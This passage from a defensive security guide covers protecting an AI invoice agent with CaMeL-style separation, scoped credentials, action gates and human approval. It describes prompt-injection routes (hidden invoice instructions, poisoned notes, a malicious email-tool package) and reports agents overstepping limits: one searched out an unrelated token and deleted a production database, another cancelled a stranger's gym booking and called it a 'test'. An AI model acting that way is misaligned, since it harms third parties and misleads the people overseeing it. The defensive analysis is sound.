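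In the main test, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases across five models without CaMeL. The rate was 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% when the researchers also forced agents to pass outside data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner could not read. This result supports letting only fixed fields pass from an agent that reads outside content to one that makes payments.

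#### Tracking where data came from

Separation protects the choice of action, but *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to CaMeL, points out that an attacker may still be able to change the values in a correctly chosen call. The last two steps of CaMeL address this. For example, a policy could require that the account number in any payment come from the supplier file, not an email. The 0.0% result does not measure this protection, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without enabling any such policies.

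Another design, *ROPE* (2026), by Ma, Xiao and colleagues, accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user. ROPE kept more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL, and in the banking tasks CaMeL stopped every attack on all five models. AutoDojo and ROPE share four authors, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. The benchmark also counts only newly written attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, the original fixed wording succeeded against ROPE more often than the new attacks, in 6.4% of cases, and a real attacker could use it.

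CaMeL's main drawback is that agents finish fewer tasks. With CaMeL, the five models in AutoDojo completed 26% to 53% of tasks, compared with 63% to 90% without a defence. The loss seems to shrink as models improve. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. With the protected channel between agents, those two dropped another 0.85 points.

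A drop of 13.4 points would send about 54 more of the invented company's 400 daily invoices to clerks. The real loss would probably be smaller, because invoices follow much the same plan every time and a developer could write and test that plan once. The company can get the most valuable part of data tracking without CaMeL. If the payment tool accepts only a supplier number and an amount, and the payment system looks up the account itself, the model has no field for an attacker's account number. This protection fails if the agent can edit the supplier file.

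### What a success rate per attempt means

Published attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released with the model in February 2026, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. It also reports that in a browser test of Opus 4.8 in May, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

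OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks through connectors, or an attack success rate of about 3.7%. Its predecessor had scored 0.998, so an upgrade can make an agent easier to attack. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had an attack success rate of zero. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed directly into GPT-5.6 but higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, as an attack in an invoice would.

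Newer models have improved further. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result to date on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

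**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 17.8% | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. After 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, the measured success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The formula predicts near certainty without safeguards. Attacks probably succeeded early in some scenarios and failed every time in others. The formula therefore overestimates the risk from repeated attempts on one target, but the measured rates are still far above the rate for a single attempt.

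An attacker can easily make 200 attempts on a mailbox by sending ten emails a day for 20 working days, and the extra emails would hardly stand out among 400 invoices. The attacker does not need to know why an attempt failed, and will know that one succeeded when the money arrives.

Some risk remains even when every attack in a test fails. Willison (2026) discusses 6,000 failed attempts to extract a secret from an email agent running Opus 4.6. He accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against production systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. With 6,000 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.05% (the last row of the table), and this limit applies only to attacks like the ones people tried.

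Attack success rates help in choosing between models and deciding whether a filter is worth adding. When setting limits on individual tools, the invented company should assume that some attack will succeed, and block the agent's access to the bank-account field at any success rate above zero.

### Checking for missed paths

A trace covers only the sources and actions that the reviewer thought of, so it helps to compare it with a list that other people compiled. OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 with input from more than 100 specialists. Seven entries apply to the invoice agent:

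| OWASP entry | Example at the invented company | Limit to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An invoice contains a hidden instruction | Restrictions on each tool |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent pays for a subscription renewal | A task boundary enforced outside the model |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A thief uses the payment token, or a clerk without payment rights gets the agent to pay | Narrow, short-lived credentials |
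| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A connector update adds a new action | New actions stay off until someone reviews them |
| Memory and context poisoning | Text from a March invoice stays in the agent's notes and affects a payment in June | No free-text notes kept between invoices |
| Cascading failures | One edit to payment terms moves nine invoices into tonight's run | A limit on the total of each payment run |
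| Human-agent trust exploitation | A clerk approves a bank change because the agent's summary calls it "verified" | A phone call that the clerk makes personally |

The entry on unexpected code execution does not apply, because the invoice agent cannot run code. The entry on communication between agents would apply if the company split the agent in two.

The memory and trust entries are the easiest to miss when tracing one email at a time. A harmful note may have no effect on the day it arrives, as with the SalesBleed records stored in the customer database. The trust entry concerns the clerk who must now approve bank changes. If the clerk sees only the agent's summary, an attacker who controls the summary can influence the approval. The clerk therefore needs to see the original email next to the supplier's existing record, and should treat any claim by the agent that it has checked the request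 as untrusted.

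## Reviewing connectors, workflow platforms and credentials

Many of the limits in a trace depend on the permissions of the connector's credential, so the reviewer has to check the credentials, the platform that stores them and the outside tools that use them.

### Whose authority a workflow runs under

When a workflow changes a record, the business system checks the rights of the account that the connector signed in with. This may be the account of the person who asked for the work or of the person who built the workflow. It may also be a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. Suppose a clerk at the invented company asks the agent to correct a supplier's address:

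| Account the connector uses | What the workflow can do (invented) | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The requesting clerk's | Whatever that clerk may do | It cannot run at night, when no clerk has signed in |
| The builder's | Whatever the finance-systems engineer may do, including creating users | The log shows the engineer's name. If she leaves, the workflow stops or goes on using a former employee's rights |
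| A shared service account | Whatever any workflow on that account has ever needed | Rights pile up, and the log shows neither who asked nor which workflow acted |

A builder who signs in to the finance system to test a connection can easily leave the workflow using that account after release by accident. A workflow can also mix accounts, for example by reading the order with the clerk's account and paying with the engineer's. The workflow's diagram may not show which account each connection uses, so the reviewer has to open the settings of every connection.

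Some employees give an agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls this a common pattern and warns that it makes it impossible to tell who carried out a transaction. Running an agent on an employee's computer under that employee's account has the same effect. An agent can also ask for a password. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets a server request more information from the user during a task, but the protocol warns developers not to use it for sensitive information.

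NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, and tying them to the user or system that operates it. The hypothetical invoice agent already has a dedicated service account. Such an account suits work that starts with an email, because an invoice can arrive when no employee is signed in. But the payment system can use the account only to identify the agent, not the person who wanted the payment.

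### The confused deputy

A program with more rights than its user can end up using those rights on the user's behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy named this the "confused deputy" problem in 1988, after an incident with a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that contained the billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

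In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent more privileges than it needs and evaluates its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust its actions. An attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests that get it to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do.

Narrower access would have reduced the damage, since nobody can persuade an agent to change contracts if its account has no right to. Checking permissions at every request would have helped less than it seems. The agent is allowed to approve payments, so a system that checks only the agent's rights would let the attacker's payments through every time. The check also has to cover the person who made the request and the task the agent is working on:

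**allowed actions = agent's rights ∩ requester's rights ∩ scope of the task**

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in every set. Suppose a warehouse worker at the invented company, who may read invoices but not pay them, asks the agent to check whether invoice 7731 matches a delivery:

| Action | Agent's rights | Warehouse worker's rights | Task: check invoice 7731 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
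| Read invoice 7731 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read invoice 7732 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Pay invoice 7731 | Yes | No | No | Refused |

If the worker adds "and please pay it today", the payment system refuses, however convincing the agent finds the request.

The rule is weaker in two situations. If a clerk with payment rights asks the agent to process the morning's mail and an email contains an injected payment instruction, the clerk's rights permit the payment, so only the task's scope can block it. An invoice that arrives at night has no requester whose rights could block a payment. The company should therefore define tasks most narrowly for work that starts with an email.

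The rule also applies to each action separately. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how a company should treat an answer that an agent assembles from several sources. A user might have the right to see each source but not the combination, and the rule would not detect this.

### Delegated access, step by step

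Delegated access applies the rule by issuing a new, narrow permission for each task. The permission takes the form of a token, a piece of data that a system accepts as proof of authority. OpenAI describes a design in which the agent exchanges a token for the task for narrower credentials. If a clerk with payment rights asked the invented agent to pay the packaging supplier's $4,180 invoice, it might work like this:

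1. **Sign-in:** the clerk signs in through the company's usual login. The agent's runtime, meaning the running software that does the agent's work, proves its own identity separately.
2. **Task token:** the company's authorisation service issues a token that contains the clerk's identity, the agent's identity and the task, "pay invoice 7731".
3. **Exchange:** the harness trades the task token for a credential that works only at the payment system, only for starting this payment, and only for five minutes. The service can refuse the exchange if the task does not cover the request.
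4. **Call:** the connector sends the credential with the payment request. The credential never enters the model's context, so the model cannot reveal it.
5. **Fresh check:** the payment system verifies the credential, then checks that the clerk still has payment rights, that the amount is below the cap and that nobody has already paid the invoice.

The fifth step matters because circumstances can change after the credential is issued. For example, the clerk might have moved to another department that morning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a central policy service to verify identity and authority for each request, and agents to supply fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call.

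The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further and ties an agent's short-lived identity to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model. If someone alters the agent, the signature no longer matches and the next critical operation fails. A company can do this for code it runs itself, but it would have more trouble with a model that a vendor hosts, because it has no copy to check and has to rely on the vendor's word.

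The invented company changes the second step for work that starts with an email. When an invoice arrives, the mail-intake software creates a task token that permits processing only that message. The model has no part in creating the token, because an injected instruction could otherwise cause it to request one with broader permissions.

### What changes with a permanent key

A connector can instead store a permanent API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. According to NIST, such keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working, but they do not prove who is calling, and they give broad access to the service's functions.

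| | Permanent key (invented) | Delegated credential (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone who has a copy | The agent's runtime, if the company also binds the credential to it |
| What it permits | Every payment function | Paying invoice 7731 |
| How long it works | Until someone cancels it | Five minutes |
| What the log shows | "Payment connector" | The clerk, the agent, the task and the invoice |

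Even with the payment cap and the hourly limit in force, a thief with the permanent key could take $1.5 million in 15 hours. A thief with the delegated credential could at most pay the packaging supplier the $4,180 the company already owed it.

The first row of the table needs an extra measure because most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a method in which the sender must also prove that it holds a private key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

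Tokens can also be too broad. A token that permits "payments" in general is little better than an API key with an expiry date. NIST notes that moving to modern authorisation protocols does not automatically prevent excessive access. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token specify details, such as one supplier and a maximum amount. The payment system has to enforce these limits, so the reviewer should try to use a token for the wrong supplier and confirm that the system refuses.

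Short-lived credentials offer little protection if an intruder controls the software that requests them. An intruder inside the invented company's harness could wait for each legitimate task and misuse its credential, or keep requesting new ones. The task limits would still apply only if the authorisation service checks each request against a real task instead of accepting whatever the harness requests.

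Many older finance systems accept only a permanent key. In that case, the company can keep the key in a credential manager and let a small intermediary program make the calls. The agent presents its short-lived credential to the intermediary, which performs the fresh check and then uses the key. The finance system should accept the key only from the intermediary's network address, because otherwise anyone with a copy of the key could bypass the intermediary.

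### Where the standards stand

Companies can already get most of the parts for this design. The main ones come from work that had nothing to do with language models:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| OpenID Connect | Carries proof of a person's sign-in from one system to another |
| SPIFFE | Gives each running program its own cryptographic identity |
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens with limited rights, so that nobody has to share a password |
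| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems |
| Transaction Tokens | Pass the original authorisation along a chain of calls. This specification is still in development |

A reviewer is likely to encounter OAuth first, because the Model Context Protocol relies on it for authorisation. Companies lack an agreed way to put OAuth and the other parts together for agents. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, proposed a project on this in February 2026. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues plan a practice guide with working examples from the centre's laboratories.

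The paper leaves several basic questions open, including how to limit an agent to the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. Its scope also excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. The planned guide would therefore cover the invented company's own invoice agent but not a supplier's agent that contacts the company to chase a payment.

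The comment period ended on April 2, and the paper received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still marked "soliciting comments" in mid-November. The centre has published a summary of the responses and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, but it has not released the practice guide. NIST has also started a blog series on the subject, which includes Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (October 2026).

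NIST (2026) published final guidelines on September 15 for protecting access tokens from misuse. The guidelines apply to tokens in general, and companies can use them now.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, is working on a draft titled *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026). The draft proposes a framework that applies existing standards instead of defining new protocols. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, a first-hand account of the draft, describes the problem as an "assembly gap". Its central argument is that agents are workloads, or running programs, and that well-tested methods of identifying workloads already exist.

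That argument is convincing for identification but weaker for permissions. If a company knows which conventional payment program is running, it knows roughly what the program will do, because the code is fixed. But the same agent can take different actions after reading different emails. The company therefore has to base an agent's permissions more on the scope of each task and less on the agent's identity.

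In August 2026, OpenAI described the IETF document as an individual draft, which represented only its authors. It has since moved forward. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, places it in the IETF's working group on workload identity, and the draft's new file name follows the IETF's pattern for drafts adopted by a group. It is still not a standard, and the February version was meant to be published as an informational document, which would not be binding even if approved.

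Other proposals compete or overlap with it, and Flanagan notes that two independent ones are both named AAuth. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), she reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's latest meeting, in San Francisco. A company buying an agent product now should ask whether it works with OAuth and the company's existing login system. If the product uses only the vendor's own identity scheme, the company may have to replace that scheme once standards are agreed.

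### What to inspect in the workflow platform

A workflow platform needs its own inspection because it can hold working credentials for every system it connects to.

#### Stored secrets

The reviewer should list every credential on the platform, what it permits, when it expires and who can read it. The search has to go beyond the platform's credential store. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

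Outside vendors may hold credentials as well. In August 2025, a thief used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, a sales chat product owned by the software company Salesloft, to export data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers:

- **Cause:** Salesloft stated that an intruder had entered its account on the code-hosting service GitHub between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.
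- **Effect:** Google's threat researchers found that the thief exported data between August 8 and 18 and searched it for more credentials, such as cloud access keys. They estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations.
- **Fix:** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20.

Strong passwords and login codes could not protect the customers, because the tokens let the thief skip the login. OAuth alone is not enough, since these tokens gave broad access and worked for anyone who held them. For each connected product, a reviewer should ask the vendor which tokens it stores, limit what those tokens can do, and where possible accept them only from the vendor's own network addresses.

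#### Public trigger addresses

Many workflows start when another program sends a request to a web address called a webhook. Some webhooks are open to the whole internet, and a long, random address offers weak protection because it can end up in logs, emails and screenshots. The reviewer should list all public webhooks, remove unused ones and confirm that the rest verify the sender of each request. The invented company's payment workflow should have no public webhook, because only the agent needs to start it.

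A flaw in n8n, a workflow platform that companies can run on their own servers, shows what an open address can expose. The flaw has the identifier CVE-2026-21858, from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities:

- **Cause:** n8n mishandled requests to certain workflows that start from a web form.
- **Effect:** an outsider without a login could read files on the server. The security company Cyera, which found the flaw, showed that the files could provide enough information to take over the platform.
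- **Fix:** n8n corrected the fault in version 1.121.0. It advised customers who could not update immediately to restrict or disable public forms and webhooks.

ServiceNow, the platform for running IT departments, had a weakness in how it identified callers, CVE-2025-12420:

- **Cause:** according to AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, a chat interface accepted the same secret on every customer's system and then matched the caller to a user by email address alone.
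- **Effect:** an outsider who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee. AppOmni used an administrator's identity to make an AI agent create a new account with full rights.
- **Fix:** ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts in October 2025 and gave the update to customers who run their own.

The ServiceNow agent was a confused deputy. It correctly applied the permissions of the user the platform gave it, but the platform had identified the wrong user. A company that applies the rule for delegated access therefore also has to test the sign-in that the rule depends on.

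#### Who may edit workflows

Anyone who can edit a workflow can use its credentials. Suppose a marketing analyst at the invented company was given editing rights across the whole platform so she could help with a newsletter. She has no payment rights in the finance system, but she could add a step to the payment workflow that would run under the payment connector's account.

Editing rights can also reach beyond the workflow. In February 2026, n8n disclosed CVE-2026-25049:

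- **Cause:** n8n did not fully contain the small formulas that users can write inside workflow steps.
- **Effect:** a user with permission to create or edit workflows could run commands on the server itself, where the platform keeps its credentials.
- **Fix:** n8n closed the gap in versions 1.123.17 and 2.5.2. Until a company updates, it should give editing rights only to people it fully trusts.

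The hypothetical company lets two engineers edit the payment workflow and requires each to approve the other's changes before release. The agent's account cannot edit it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise companies to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

#### Patches

A reviewer needs to know who installs the platform's security updates and how quickly. The vendor usually installs them on a hosted platform, but if the company runs the platform on its own servers, someone at the company has to read the vendor's advisories and act on them.

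Updating regularly is safer than waiting for news of a flaw. n8n released the fix for its form flaw on November 18, 2025, and the details became public on January 7, 2026. By then, companies that updated every month were already safe, but those that had waited had to install the update while attackers could read the details too. The reviewer should compare the installed version with the vendor's latest advisory instead of accepting the answer that updates are automatic.

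#### Test and production

Testing gives little protection if a test agent can reach live systems. In April 2026, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a car-rental software startup. According to a public account by the startup's founder, Jer Crane, the coding agent was doing a routine job in the test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider.

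The agent had no suitable credential, so it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane wrote that the startup had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it also permitted deletions. Railway's interface accepted the token and deleted the production volume. At first, Crane had only a three-month-old backup to work from, but Railway later recovered the data.

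Crane's account is the best evidence for which token the agent used and why that token existed, because he had access to the startup's files. It is weaker evidence for who was to blame, because he was a customer harmed by the incident. He also published the agent's explanation of its mistake, but an explanation that a model generates after the event may not reflect what caused the action.

The deletion was possible because the token had too many rights, it was stored in a readable file, and the agent could reach the production system from its test environment. Removing any one of these weaknesses would have prevented the deletion.

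In the invented company, the test agent runs on a separate copy of the platform with made-up suppliers and bank accounts. The network blocks connections from the test platform to the live finance system, and the live system rejects test credentials. The reviewer confirms both by attempting the connection and trying test credentials on the live system. The reviewer also searches the test environment for live credentials and checks what each one permits, since a token's stated purpose can be wrong.

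### Outside tools and their updates

Agents often use tools that other companies or volunteers wrote. The reviewer first needs to know who publishes each tool, who maintains it and which other software it includes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a harmful tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. They recommend a registry of trusted components and a list of approved tools and versions, which the company regularly checks.

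Tool descriptions need checking too. An agent chooses between tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the agencies note that agents select tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If one invoice reader is described as "the most accurate and secure option", the agent may choose it because of that wording alone. The company can rewrite all descriptions in the same plain format.

A company should approve only the functions of a service that an agent needs. OpenAI advises companies to treat each connected tool as a grant of specific capabilities. A connector to a supplier database might offer functions to search, edit and delete records. The hypothetical agent only needs to search records and change addresses, so the company can leave the other functions switched off.

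An update can change this selection. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write function after an update. It recommends blocking new functions until the responsible owner has reviewed them. For software the company installs itself, the simplest method is to stay on the approved version and turn off automatic updates. Security fixes then need a quick, separate review, or the company will run old versions with known flaws.

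Fixing the version does not work for a tool that runs on somebody else's server. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent discover the available tools while it is running, so the operator of a remote server can add a function without the company installing anything. A gateway between the agent and the server can catch this:

1. When the owner approves a tool, the gateway saves its name, description and input schema.
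2. Each time the server sends its list of tools, the gateway compares the list with the saved copy.
3. Tools that match go through to the agent. The gateway hides new or changed ones and notifies the owner.

Suppose the operator of the tax-number lookup adds a function called "update supplier details". The gateway would continue to show the agent only the lookup. Without the gateway, the agent might discover the new function and start sending it supplier data within an hour. Comparing only tool names would miss a change to an existing tool, such as a new input field for the supplier's bank account.

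The gateway cannot detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its description stays the same. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an unofficial software package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. After 15 harmless versions, its developer added a line of code that secretly copied every email to an outside address, while the tool's name and apparent purpose stayed the same.

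Pinning the version would have protected companies that had approved an earlier release, but not a company that first installed the package after the change. A reviewer who read the code could have found the extra line. A company cannot read the code of a remote tool, so it can only protect itself by limiting what the agent sends and what the tool's credential permits. The example company's lookup service needs a tax number and a country. If the connector can send only those two fields, a dishonest operator cannot use it to collect bank details.

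## Deciding which actions need a rule check or human approval

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do, but it can still make a wrong request within those limits. A company can catch some of these requests with an action gate, a check outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each proposed action. The model fills in a structured request, and ordinary code compares it with the company's records before the request reaches a business system.

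### One payment request

To pay the packaging supplier, the model in the invented agent fills in four fields. The harness adds two more, which the model cannot change:

```
action:    start payment
supplier:  0412
invoice:   7731
amount:    4,180.00 USD
task:      process message 58213   (added by the harness)
agent:     invoice-agent-01        (added by the harness)
```

The gate then runs these checks:

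| Check | What the gate finds (invented) | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | All present, a positive amount, nothing extra | Block |
| Task | Invoice 7731 arrived in message 58213 | Block |
| Rights | The agent's account may start payments, and no employee made the request | Block |
| Order | A purchase order for $4,180 names the same supplier, and the warehouse has confirmed delivery | Hold |
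| Cap | $4,180 is below $5,000 | Hold |
| Rate | This is the sixth payment this hour, and the limit is 10 | Hold until the next hour |
| Supplier record | The bank account has not changed in the past 30 days | Hold |
| Invoice status | Posted, unpaid and undisputed | Block |

This request passes every check, so the gate forwards it to the payment workflow. A block ends a request, while most holds put it in a queue for an employee. If the gate cannot complete a check, for example, because the purchase-order system is down, it should stop the action (fail closed).

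The order check uses the purchase order and the delivery record because the agent cannot write to either. Comparing the payment request with the ledger would prove little, since the agent also posts invoices there. If the model misread $1,480 as $4,180, both would contain the same wrong figure.

The gate also has to read the invoice's status and mark the invoice as "being paid" in a single step. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrive a second apart, the gate could read the invoice as unpaid both times.

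Some harm builds up over several requests. If the gate holds a $9,000 payment, the model might submit two payments of $4,500, each below the cap. The gate therefore needs to add up the payments for each invoice and each supplier.

Other combinations are harder to detect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable.

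The gate records which sources each new file came from, so it can connect the attachment to the raw rows. In 120 runs with an attack, an agent using a small open model carried out unauthorised actions in 52 runs without the gate and 6 with it. In 120 harmless runs, the agent completed 104 tasks without the gate and 100 with it. But the method depends on complete records. When part of the log was missing and the gate blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

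### Typed action contracts

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, propose a way to write such rules down. For each action, developers create a typed action contract, which specifies:

- the action's name and purpose
- the input fields and the kind of value each one accepts
- the permission the user needs
- the checks to run on the input
- the function in the business application that performs the action

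The software checks which actions the current user may perform and shows the model only those. When the model proposes one, the software checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the same validation the application uses for human users. The application then makes the change through its own code. Sensitive workflows require the user's confirmation. If a request to update "John" matches three clients, the software returns all three names instead of choosing one.

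Sohail and Haider tested the system in a customer-management application with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They ran 25 scenarios, including incomplete requests, ambiguous names and actions the user had no right to take. They then repeated the scenarios without the permission filter, the input checks and the confirmation step.

| | All checks on | Three checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed correctly | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
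| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Average time per routine action | About 6.0 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

Both unsafe changes affected the wrong client. The application's own security could not stop them because the user was allowed to edit clients and the data was valid. That security did block three unauthorised requests that the missing permission filter would have caught.

The checks also helped the model finish its work. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and phone number, the full system named the missing fields and the model asked for them. Without the checks, the model received only "Failed to create client" and guessed values until the third attempt succeeded. A gate should therefore tell the model which field is wrong. Telling the model that a payment exceeded the $5,000 cap is less wise, since that could prompt it to split the payment. The gate can send that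 reason to the operators instead.

The test is too small to establish how safe the design is. With one run per scenario, zero unsafe changes in 25 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%, and the difference between zero and two could easily be chance. A permission check in code needs fewer trials because its result does not depend on the model, but the contracts must still be correct. One faulty contract caused five validation failures in a row before the developers corrected it.

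Several other questions remain open:

- **Attacks:** no scenario contained hostile text, so the results do not cover prompt injection.
- **Other work:** the test used one application, one model and six contracts.
- **Which check helped:** Sohail and Haider report that removing each check increased the failures it was meant to prevent, but they removed all three together and left separate tests for later.
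- **Speed:** they put the system at 13.5 times the speed of manual work, but took the manual times from industry benchmarks instead of timing anyone.

The result for multi-step jobs is also hard to interpret. All of these jobs failed without the confirmation step, and Sohail and Haider attribute the failures to the loss of a pause for review. But a click on "confirm" gives the model no new information, so the cause may have been a timing fault in the software.

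### Four classes of action

A company that has rated its agent's actions by impact and reversibility can sort them into four classes. For the invented invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Class | What the gate does | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Allows and logs the action | Read an email, match an invoice, draft an entry |
| Rule-checked | Allows the action if every rule passes | Post a matched invoice, change an address or payment terms, pay a matched invoice of up to $5,000 to an established supplier |
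| Human-approved | Holds the action for a manager | Pay more than $5,000, pay a new supplier for the first time, pay an invoice that differs from its order |
| Forbidden | Blocks the action, which the agent's account also has no right to perform | Change a bank account, sign or renew a contract, delete logs, change its own rights |

The company previously refused every payment above $5,000. Now the gate holds these payments until a manager approves them, so the agent still can't pay more than $5,000 on its own.

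An action's class depends on the details of the request as well as the action's name. For example, "Start payment" may need a rule check or human approval, depending on the amount and the supplier. Unclassified actions should be forbidden.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. If the agent decided, the same error could cause both the harmful action and the failure to ask for approval. For example, an agent that mistakes a subscription renewal for routine invoice work could renew the subscription without asking.

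#### The gym booking

In an incident reported in Australia in August 2026, a man whom ABC News called Andrew used OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act as a personal assistant, to book his gym classes. The agent found a way around the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

Andrew then asked whether the agent could move him up a waiting list. The gym's booking system did not check whether users were cancelling their own places, which let the agent remove the person at the top of the list. The agent reported that it had "tested" the method and that Andrew had moved from fourth place to third. He asked it to put the other customer back, but it could not.

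The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal. A rule telling the agent to ask before doing anything harmful might not have prevented it, because the removal served Andrew's goal and the agent's message described it as a test. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Andrew asked the agent to move him up, but Information Age reports that he only asked whether it could. If Information Age is right, the agent acted without any instruction to move him.

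The evidence comes mainly from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports considerable public doubt about his story. The Directorate's notice relies on ABC's report. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database also took an unrequested step to get past an obstacle, so there is evidence of this pattern beyond Andrew's case.

A gate could have blocked the removal with a rule that the agent may cancel only its user's bookings. The gate can apply that rule only if the agent has a separate "cancel booking" action that names the customer. If the agent instead uses a general tool for sending web requests, the gate may receive only an address and some data, and cannot easily distinguish a cancellation from a search. A company should therefore give its agents specific actions wherever it can.

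#### Letting users set the rules

Individual users are also poorly placed to set the classes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time, another relied on a reviewing model, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

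People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than people who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in the rule-writing group. A company should therefore use "human-approved" only where a person can add information, and settle the other cases with a rule or a ban.

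### What an approval request should show

Suppose the packaging supplier sends another invoice, this time for $9,600. The gate holds the payment and shows the manager this request:

| Item | What the manager sees (invented) |
|---|---|
| Effect | Pay the packaging supplier by instant transfer. Nobody can reverse it |
| Amount | $9,600 |
| Destination | Account ending 3318, unchanged for two years |
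| Source of the instruction | Invoice 7802, which arrived by email. No employee requested the payment |
| What changed | The order was for $8,000. The invoice adds $1,600 for express delivery |
| Evidence | Links to the email, the order and the delivery record |

Code should fill in the effect, amount and destination from the request and the company's records, not from the model's summary. The approval should apply only to these exact details. If the amount or account changes afterwards, the gate must require a new approval. The gate should also repeat its own checks before paying, in case somebody has already paid the invoice.

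OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination instead of just the name of a familiar service. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that the prompt should show whether the action is reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found 31 in which the approval prompt gave users too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

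Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a request matters. They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
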